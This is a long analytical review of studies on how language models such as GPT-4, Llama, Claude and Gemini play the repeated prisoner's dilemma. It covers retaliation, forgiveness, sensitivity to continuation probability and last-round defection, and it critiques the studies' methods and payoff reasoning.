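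Defecting was also the better choice for GPT-4. Akata and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and the programmed partner never retaliated. GPT-4 earned nothing in round one and 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90. If it had retaliated once and then cooperated, it would have earned 74. Its defections left the partner with 10 points instead of 74 and reduced the pair's total from 148 to 100. GPT-4's behaviour could therefore reflect either a grudge or a correct judgement that this partner was safe to exploit.

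GPT-4 did forgive when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It retaliated in round two and resumed cooperation in round three. Experiments with people have found a similar effect. A defection that may have been an accident is weaker evidence about what the partner will do next, so there is more reason to give the partner another chance. But GPT-4 could also have changed its play because it took the sentence about mistakes as a hint to be lenient.

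Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In one version, GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly, but the participants' average scores did not clearly change.

A longer experiment had more mixed results. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times and usually showed the models only the ten most recent rounds.

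One study scored each model on several traits. A "nice" player is not the first to defect, a "retaliatory" player answers an unprovoked defection at once, and a "forgiving" player resumes cooperation once the opponent does. A tit-for-tat player can therefore be both retaliatory and forgiving. No model had all three traits against any opponent, although the combination made tit-for-tat successful in Axelrod's tournaments.

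Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the opponent defected less than about 30% of the time, playing much like unconditional cooperators. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost every time. Fontana and colleagues describe its play as exploitative, but grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, would be enough to produce this jump. Against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player would cooperate in only about ten of the hundred rounds. Fontana and colleagues' own statistical comparison also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger.

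These opponents ignored everything the model did, so cooperating with them could not bring a later benefit. The experiment can therefore show how a model reacts to defection, but not whether the model uses reciprocity to influence a partner.

Llama 2's apparent forgiveness could also come from difficulty with a long prompt. Against an opponent that always defected, it was defecting almost constantly after five to ten rounds. When its prompt included the full history, it then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds.

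Not all later models are more forgiving. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o still played grim trigger, as GPT-4 had in Akata and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 would resume cooperation after mutual defection. Llama 3.3 was among the most cooperative of the five models in that experiment, unlike the Llama 3 that Fontana and colleagues tested, though the prompts and opponents also differed. Newer models still differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how 25 models respond to a partner's cooperation and defection, and found overall cooperation rates between 1.5% and 71.5%.

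The newer models that Han and colleagues tested generally followed their own previous move more closely than the partner's. They may therefore be repeating themselves more than reciprocating, and two players that repeat themselves can produce long runs of mutual cooperation or defection that look like reciprocity. This pattern doesn't rule out reciprocity, because a grim-trigger player, which keeps defecting once its partner has defected, also repeats its own defections.

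### The same partner or any partner

A model that cooperates to keep a partner's cooperation should cooperate less when that partner will not return. The October 2026 study *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tested this with five small open models, which played 100 rounds with either a fixed or a changing opponent. The study compared the results with an earlier experiment on people.

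| Players | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi Mini MoE (Microsoft) | 28% | 50% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% |

People cooperated about half as often when partners changed, and no model's cooperation rate fell nearly as much. Gemma's rate fell by 5 percentage points, Falcon 7B's stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more with changing partners. The researchers concluded that several models had a strong tendency to cooperate whatever the situation.

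This is a plausible reading of Qwen's results, since Qwen cooperated every time, even with partners it would not meet again. But its total of 300 points in each condition means that its opponents also cooperated in every round, so the results don't show whether it would have retaliated against a defection.

Phi's results are harder to interpret because the two conditions differed in more than whether the partner changed. With a fixed partner, both players could see past defections and retaliate, so a few early defections could have set off a long series of them. With changing partners, the model had no history with its opponent and the opponent had no memory, which would have prevented this. Phi may therefore have cooperated more with changing partners because it is quite responsive to a partner's defections, although the averages at first suggest the opposite.

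The researchers did not repeat the games in independent runs, so Phi's increase may also be partly due to chance. They told the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to compute the best strategy, so the choices are weaker evidence of how these models play by default.

Pal and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on larger models, removing every mention of later rounds from their prompt and stating that there would be no further interaction with the other agent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had each cooperated in the first round of the repeated game in all 50 trials, but cooperated in none after the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 41 to 8. These four models responded strongly to the prospect of more rounds with the same partner, though the comparison can't separate the effect of meeting that partner again from the effect of having more rounds at all. Llama 3.3 cooperated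 in all 50 trials under both prompts, so it probably wasn't opening the repeated game with cooperation to secure its partner's cooperation later.

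## Whether the threat of future punishment changes what models do

The more likely a game is to continue, the more a defector can expect to lose from a partner's retaliation. A model that responds to the threat of punishment should therefore cooperate less when another round becomes less likely. Researchers have tested this by changing the stated chance of another round while keeping the payoffs fixed. Two Gemini models cooperated much less as the chance fell, but several models from other companies cooperated in the first round regardless of the stated chance.

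### How a player should respond

The grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 applies to a partner who punishes a single defection forever. Tit-for-tat is a weaker threat, because a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does. A player can take advantage of this by alternating between defection and cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

- In round one, the player defects on a cooperating partner and earns 5.
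- In round two, the partner copies that defection while the player cooperates, so the player earns 0.
- In round three, the partner copies the cooperation and the player defects again, earning another 5.

The third round happens with probability d², the fifth with probability d⁴, and so on, so the player expects 5/(1 − d²) points in total. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − d). Because 1 − d² equals (1 − d)(1 + d), cooperation is at least as good when

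3(1 + d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 2/3.

When d is 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat expects 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating. In general, alternating earns more than cooperating when d is below (T − R)/(R − S).

A player usually doesn't know the partner's strategy either. Suppose the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round, and the player must pick one of the same two strategies. If the partner always defects, a grim-trigger player earns 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the same as a constant defector afterwards, so grim trigger costs 1 point. If the partner plays grim trigger, a player who does the same gains

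3/(1 − d) − (5 + d/(1 − d)) = (4d − 2)/(1 − d).

At even odds, this gain must be at least 1 point to make up for the possible loss, which requires 4d − 2 ≥ 1 − d, or d ≥ 0.6. The general formula for this threshold is (T + P − R − S)/(T − S). It gives 0.9 for the experiment with an S of −15, in which people cooperated very little at a continuation probability of 0.75.

The same calculation works for odds other than even. The table shows how confident a player needs to be that the partner plays grim trigger for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

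| Chance of another round | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.33 | Cooperation never pays |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 196 | 0.5% |

If people trust their partners to different degrees, the share who cooperate should therefore rise gradually with d. A model that expects the same of its partner every time could instead switch abruptly at one value of d. Either pattern would be sensible, but a player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate steadily when d is below 0.5, or to cooperate more when another round becomes less likely.

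Four sets of experiments varied the chance of another round, but only some tested chances both above and below the thresholds.

| Experiment | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Even odds | Chances of another round tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 |
| Pal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 |
| *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
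| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |

Opening moves give the clearest evidence of whether the threat of future punishment changes what a model does, because in later rounds the model also reacts to what its partner has done. A short game leaves less time for the partner to defect and the model to retaliate, so a model's overall cooperation rate can rise in shorter games even if its strategy stays the same.

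### Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments. In six of them, they entered two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that chose at random. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player met every other player once, for a total of 276 matches. After each round, the match ended with the stated probability, and no match went beyond 30 rounds.

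The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the stopping probability, up to twenty previous rounds of the current match and the goal of maximising their total score. The models wrote a short explanation and then chose between actions labelled C and D, so they could easily recognise the game. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Models | Chance of stopping | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
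| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, with a random player added back each phase | 10% | 84% | 87% |

The seventh tournament had a 10% chance of stopping, and most of its players were language models. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and GPT-4o mini each cooperated in 96% of their moves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 92.5%.

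When the game had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, too high for cooperation to be worthwhile, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell to 2%. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a model responds to the chance of future punishment. GPT-4o mini had the same information and incentives but cooperated nearly every time.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate could have risen from 87% to 96% as matches got shorter without any change in its strategy. When a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so a model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later would cooperate more often than in longer matches. The probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round better separate a change in strategy from the effect of match length.

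| Model and chance of stopping | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5% | 19% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100% | 17% | No cases | No cases |

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner defected on it and the match continued, about as often as in the longer games. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play at 75% as unconditional cooperation, but it seems to have kept its usual strategy regardless of the chance that the match would end.

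Gemini 2.5 Flash's smaller drop, from 85% to 77%, is harder to interpret because its partners also changed. With a 10% chance of stopping, the random player and a program that alternates between cooperation and defection gradually died out. With a 25% chance, two copies of each remained until the end, so Gemini met more defections and had more reason to retaliate. With the same 10% chance of stopping, Gemini's cooperation rate was 7 percentage points higher in the tournament made up mostly of language models than against the classic strategies, which suggests how much partners can matter.

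Cooperation rates also varied between tournaments with the same stopping probability. At 10%, Gemini cooperated after a partner's defection 3% of the time in the standard tournament and 11% of the time in the one that kept bringing back a random player. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as an adaptation to a noisier environment, but the prompt contained nothing about other matches, so Gemini could only have reacted to the moves in its current match. Gemini's drop from 3% to 2% between the 10% and 25% tournaments means very little, because it is much smaller than the gap between the two tournaments at 10%.

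The threat of punishment did not always keep Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating, even when games were expected to be long. With a 10% chance of the game ending after each round, it cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have started every breakdown. Gemini almost always continued mutual cooperation once it was established, so most breakdowns probably began with a defection in the first round. That mistake loses many points in a game that lasts ten rounds on average, though Gemini had no information that its partner was playing grim trigger.

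### How selection affected the tournaments

Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave more copies to strategies that had scored well. They divided a strategy's average score per move by the mean of these averages across all strategies, squared the result and multiplied it by the strategy's current number of copies:

new copies = old copies × (own average ÷ mean average)².

They rounded the results to whole numbers. If the total was then above 24, they removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, and if it was below 24, they added copies of the highest-scoring one.

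Rounding hides moderate differences in score when each strategy starts with two copies. Before the final adjustment, a strategy must score about 12% above the mean to gain a third copy, or about 13% below it to lose one. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a sweet spot where many strategies can coexist, but rounding produces the same result whenever all the scores are within about 12% of the mean.

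At 75%, the differences were large enough for selection to work quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16, GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase, and the only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Gemini had done well by exploiting cooperators, but by the end none were left. The survivors nearly always defected against one another, so they must have been earning about 1 point per move.

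The 75% tournament also provides limited evidence about GPT-4o mini because of its early exit. It made only 194 moves, against a population that was still fairly mixed, while most of Gemini's moves came later, when almost all the players defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. The difference between 2% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one prompt and two inexpensive models that their makers have since replaced.

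### Five models and four stopping probabilities

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of changing partners by asking models for their moves after invented histories. They had originally told the models that the interaction would last "several rounds". For this experiment, they added that it had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. The table shows how many of fifty answers were cooperative in selected situations.

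| Model and situation | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, opening round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after DD | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3, opening round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3, after DD | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, opening round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5, after DC | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after DD | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening round, first set of counts | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
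| Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening round, second set of counts | 49 | 37 | 25 | 23 |

The paper's two sets of counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't match. Both show Gemini opening with cooperation less often as the chance of the game stopping rose, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

GPT-5 responded differently. When the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round, it still opened with cooperation and kept up mutual cooperation, but it restored cooperation after a defection much less often. After exploiting a cooperative partner, it went back to cooperating in 43 of 50 trials when the chance of ending was 1%, but in only 9 of 50 when it was 50%. This makes sense, because a player who restores cooperation earns less now and benefits only if the game continues.

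Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical answers at all four stopping probabilities. GPT-4o always opened with cooperation too, and only its chance of cooperating after mutual defection varied, rising and falling with no consistent relation to the stopping probability. All five models always retaliated after a partner's defection, at every stopping probability.

For some models, mentioning a stopping probability mattered more than its value. Llama 3.3 played a forgiving version of tit-for-tat under the original prompt, but switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping, whether 1% or 50%. With a 1% chance, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average, which gives a player no obvious reason to become less forgiving. The added sentence may have led Llama to treat the game as a textbook one, or Llama may just be very sensitive to wording.

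Cooperating in the first round is not clearly a mistake when the game has a 50% chance of stopping after each round, since cooperating with a grim-trigger partner then earns exactly as much as defecting. Claude's problem is still its mild punishment, which lets a constant defector earn 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. At a 50% chance of stopping, the defector expects about 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 for a cooperator. Claude gave the same answers whatever the chance of stopping, but they became easier to exploit as that chance rose. When it was 1%, 2% of the opponents that Pal and colleagues generated at random would earn more against Claude's strategy than a copy of that strategy would. The share was 22% at a 10% chance of stopping, 50% at 20% and 100% at 50%.

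A model can also pass this check at all four continuation probabilities without responding to them, because grim trigger is an equilibrium for any probability of at least 0.5. Llama's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at all four, while the strategies of Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that adapted most sensibly, were never equilibria.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o distinguish a game that might continue from one that will not, since neither cooperated when the prompt ruled out further interaction. They must stop opening with cooperation somewhere between a 50% chance of another round and no chance. A player who wants only points should defect in that range, but Pal and colleagues did not test any values in it, so both models may switch at a sensible point.

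### People and models under the same rules

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* covers part of that range and adds a comparison with people. Zheng, Zhou and Wang copied a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, including its instructions, so they told each model in the prompt that it was "an UCLA undergraduate". They explained a 75% chance of another round, for instance, as the roll of a four-sided die, with a 4 ending the match. Each session had 24 players, four copies of each of six models. The researchers told the players that their choices could not affect how later partners treated them. They ran the sessions once with the continuation probability rising and once with it falling, to balance out any order effect.

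The table shows cooperation rates over all rounds, for random endings and for the fixed lengths that match them on average.

| Players | Random, d = 0 | Random, d = 0.5 | Random, d = 0.75 | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| All six models | 33% | 38% | 38% | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 83% | 82% | 31% | 31% | 36% |
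| The other four models | 9% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 16% | 18% |

The last two rows are simple averages across models, so they don't combine exactly into the row above them.

Cooperation among people rose gradually as another round became more likely. They cooperated in 27% of their moves when the probability of another round was 0.5, although cooperation is not an equilibrium until 0.54 with these payoffs, and they were still far from full cooperation at 0.75. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation rates likewise became high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about the partner. The even-odds threshold measures this condition better than the grim-trigger threshold.

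Taken together, the six models cooperated at almost the same rate at continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75. This is harder to justify than a flat response between two high probabilities, because all three thresholds for these payoffs lie between 0.5 and 0.75.

The models' extra cooperation when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability of zero looks even odder beside the longer games. People cooperated more under a random ending than under a fixed one only when future rounds could sustain cooperation. The difference was about 17 percentage points when games averaged two rounds and 16 points when they averaged four, but people cooperated no more when the average was one, which ruled out a second round. The models cooperated 17, 17 and 14 points more under random endings with average lengths of one, two and four rounds, so the increase was as large when a second round was impossible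 as when the game could continue.

The two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference between random endings and fixed lengths. They cooperated in just over 80% of their moves under every random ending and in about a third under every fixed length. Their behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the ending and hardly at all on the actual chance of another round. In the other four models, the difference was never more than about 4 percentage points in either direction.

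Some of those four may still have responded to the future in ways that the averages hide. GPT-4o cooperated in 31% of its moves at 0, 48% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3%, 23% and 14%. The rise from 0 to 0.5 is in the expected direction. The later fall could come from retaliation, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always defected and longer matches gave other players more rounds to respond. But people also had more time to retaliate in longer matches, and their cooperation kept rising. Opening-round rates for each model would help to separate the effect of retaliation from the response to the future.

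### A flat response at high probabilities

Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They concluded that cooperation is insensitive to this probability.

| Chance of another round | Cooperative moves | Confidence needed that the partner plays grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
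| 0.7 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 11% |

All three probabilities are above the grim-trigger, tit-for-tat and even-odds thresholds for these payoffs, so a model that calculates correctly could cooperate at all three. The last column shows that only a fairly distrustful player would need to change its behaviour within this range. A model that put the chance of its partner reciprocating above one half would be right to treat 0.7 and 0.9 the same, and most partners in these games did cooperate.

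The scoring method also makes it harder to detect whether models respond to the stated probability, because that probability determines how much the later rounds count. The first three rounds make up about 66% of the score at a probability of 0.7 and 34% at 0.9. If cooperation usually broke down over time, identical play would score higher at 0.7, which could offset a real increase in cooperation at 0.9.

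The dip at 0.8 is probably chance. All six models had their lowest scores there, but they were playing one another, so their scores were not independent. When Tewolde and colleagues kept the probability at 0.8 but showed the models two or four past rounds instead of three, the models cooperated in 85% of their moves both times.

They also cite Pal and colleagues as having found the same insensitivity. Pal and colleagues did find it in Claude Sonnet 4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 responded to the chance of another round. GPT-5's response was small until that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.5, so a test limited to probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 would probably have missed it.

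## What models do when they know which round is the last

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who knows which round is last and wants only points should defect in it, however long the game has been. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models do this, while several Claude models often cooperate to the end. There is much less evidence that any model reasons backwards from the last round and so defects earlier.

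### Working backwards from round ten

In a game of exactly ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no later round depends on round ten. That round is therefore like a single game, and the player should defect whatever it believes about the partner.

Defecting in round nine depends on what the player believes the partner will do in round ten. The reason to cooperate in round nine is to keep the partner cooperating in round ten, and that reason disappears if the player expects the partner to defect then anyway. To defect in round eight, the player must also expect the partner to expect the player to defect in round ten. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief, so round one needs nine.

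Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting spread of defection to earlier rounds unravelling. The table shows why each step is tempting when both players plan to cooperate until a certain round and then defect for good, and either player retaliates if the other defects sooner.

| Both players start defecting in | Points for each player | Points for a player who starts one round sooner |
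|---|---|---|
| No round | 30 | 32 |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 |
| Round 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Round 1 | 10 | Not possible |

A player always gains 2 points by defecting one round before the partner, but if both start defecting one round earlier, each loses 2 points. If they follow this reasoning back to the first round, they each earn 10 points instead of 30.

Defecting in the last round of a ten-round game is weak evidence of backward induction, because it only requires recognizing that there is no round eleven. Cooperating in round nine isn't necessarily a mistake, because the partner may not have reasoned backward from the last round.

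### Why a rational player may cooperate until near the end

In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperation can be rational for much of a game of known length if a player thinks there is a small chance that the partner will play tit-for-tat no matter what.

A simplified calculation shows how small the doubt can be. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. With k rounds left, the player compares defecting throughout with a plan to cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move, and defect in the last round.

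- Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan earns 3(k − 1) + 5 points and constant defection earns 5 + (k − 1), so cooperating gains 2(k − 1).
- Against a constant defector, the cooperative plan loses 1 point in its first round and nothing after that.

The cooperative plan is at least as good when 2(k − 1)p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/(2k − 1).

| Rounds left | Chance of tit-for-tat needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
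| 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | Cooperation never pays |

With ten rounds left, a one-in-nineteen chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is enough to justify cooperating. The full argument by Kreps and colleagues is stronger, because even a partner who only wants points would do better to imitate a tit-for-tat player and defect near the end than to defect from the start.

In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) analyze a version in which one player moves first in each round and the other sees that move before replying. Two cooperators earn 7 each, two defectors earn 4 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 12 while the cooperator earns nothing. In the last of ten rounds, a selfish second mover will defect, so the first mover should cooperate only if 7p ≥ 4, where p is the probability they assign to their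 partner playing tit-for-tat. That probability must therefore be at least 4/7 in the last round, but it can be lower in earlier rounds.

In the early rounds, a selfish second mover imitates tit-for-tat perfectly, so the first mover learns nothing about which kind of partner it has. Later, the second mover defects with some probability. If it cooperates despite the growing temptation, the first mover has more reason to think it is a genuine tit-for-tat player, which keeps trust just high enough for cooperation to continue.

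A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round of either version when both players move at once. A model's cooperation rate in round ten is therefore better evidence of whether it is playing for points than its rate in round nine.

### What people do

People cooperate for most of a ten-round game and then stop. In the 1980s, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games, and cooperation ended in earlier rounds as the players gained experience, according to Cox and colleagues' summary of earlier research. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel later found that players settle on threshold strategies, cooperating conditionally up to a chosen round and defecting after it. The threshold moves earlier very slowly from game to game, which isn't what one would expect from people who had worked out the whole game in advance.

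John Kagel and Peter McGee recorded what people were thinking by having teams of two discuss each move in a private chat. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. They didn't consider that their opponents might be making the same plan. Kagel and McGee also found no sign that teams pretended to be tit-for-tat players, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues suggests they would.

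Cox and colleagues tested the theory by removing the doubt it relies on. People played five games and then five more against new opponents, who could see how the second movers had behaved in the first set. The players had not known that anyone would see these records. A player whose record showed selfish play could no longer pass as a tit-for-tat player, so cooperation should have fallen, but it rose. Cox and colleagues think that people guess how long a partner will keep cooperating without considering whether a rational partner would behave that way.

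In the studies that Affonso cites, people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Some people still cooperate when it can't earn them anything, but most who cooperated earlier have stopped by then.

### The players have to know the ending

An experiment can test backward induction only if it tells the players when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the models cooperated in 89 to 95% of their valid moves, averaged over blocks of rounds, right up to round fifteen. The prompts did not tell them when the game would end, so the corrected version of the paper no longer treats this steady cooperation as a failure to reason backwards.

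The models would not have needed to know the game's exact length to use backward induction, because an upper limit is enough. If the game can't go beyond round fifteen, players should defect in that round if they reach it, and the same reasoning then applies to round fourteen. The models were not told a limit, so round fifteen looked to them like any other round.

### Twenty-five models in games of announced length

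Affonso ran the largest experiment in which models knew which round was the last. The study covers 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games, ten of which are about cooperation. The prompt told the models how many rounds there would be and which one they were playing. The models saw the full history and could write out their reasoning before choosing.

Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, which were more capable, played only against fixed strategies, once per combination.

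The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two, averaged over the cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
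| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Affonso sorts the models into three types. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate more than half the time in round ten. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round nine but almost never in round ten. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, hardly cooperate at all.

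The cut-offs leave out some informative cases. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten, almost the same drop as Gemini 3 Pro's, but it misses the second category because it started just under 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of the three categories, since its cooperation roughly halved in the last round. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated at the same rate in both rounds. A model's behaviour in the last round can therefore change a lot from one version to the next.

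Gemini 3 Pro clearly responds to the last round. It played 61 of these games and never cooperated in the last round. But it cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, so there is no sign of unravelling.

Affonso compares this pattern to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. The theory fits the behaviour, but so does a simpler explanation. Against an opponent that always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, the most possible. Gemini could find this plan without considering its opponent's beliefs, and such an opponent has no beliefs about its partner to manipulate. The theory predicts that players will start to defect with some probability before the last round, whereas Gemini's cooperation held steady and then stopped all at once.

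GPT-5 Nano is the hardest to interpret because two kinds of reasoning would lead it to defect in every round, as it does. It could be using full backward induction, or it could be treating each round as a separate game, which is how Affonso describes it. A prompt that gives a high chance of another round instead of a fixed ending could help distinguish the two. A model that reasons backwards would then have no known last round to start from and might cooperate, while a model that treats rounds separately would still defect.

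### How the same models treat their partners

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had just cooperated or defected. These two rates are not broken down by the model's own previous move, unlike the four probabilities that Pal and colleagues measured.

| Model | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
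| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

These rates aren't enough to justify the label "grudge-holder". Affonso links it to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat players retaliate just as reliably, and the table doesn't show separately what a model does once its partner starts cooperating again. Affonso also applies the label inconsistently. GPT-4.1 meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder and forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, but Affonso lists it among the strict reciprocators.

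Gemini 3 Pro and Claude may have played quite similarly until the last round, and Gemini's defection in that round accounts for part of the gap between them. One in nine of the moves behind these rates comes from round ten, where Gemini always defected. If its partners cooperated about as often in round nine as in earlier rounds, Gemini cooperated after a partner's cooperation roughly 87% of the time before round ten, not far below Claude's 92.8%.

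Llama 3.3 seems to cooperate more with partners who have just defected, and Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this. Pal and colleagues did not find this pattern in the same model, which cooperated after mutual cooperation in all 50 of their trials. The pattern may therefore depend on the prompt or on the mix of games.

Differences in opponents also affect cooperation rates. Affonso reports that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small Haiku models and suggests that cooperation rises with capability. But the Haiku models played other language models, and their partners defected about half the time. Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, which defected 28% of the time. Opponents probably explain a good part of the gap. They don't explain all of it, because Haiku also cooperated less right after a partner's cooperation (68.5%).

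### Does Claude value cooperation for its own sake?

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models that keep cooperating in round ten, something they pursue for its own sake even when it loses them points. Affonso connects this to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, but concedes that these models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

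A player doesn't need backward induction to defect in the last round, so a simpler explanation may be that the models reciprocate out of habit and give no special weight to the round number.

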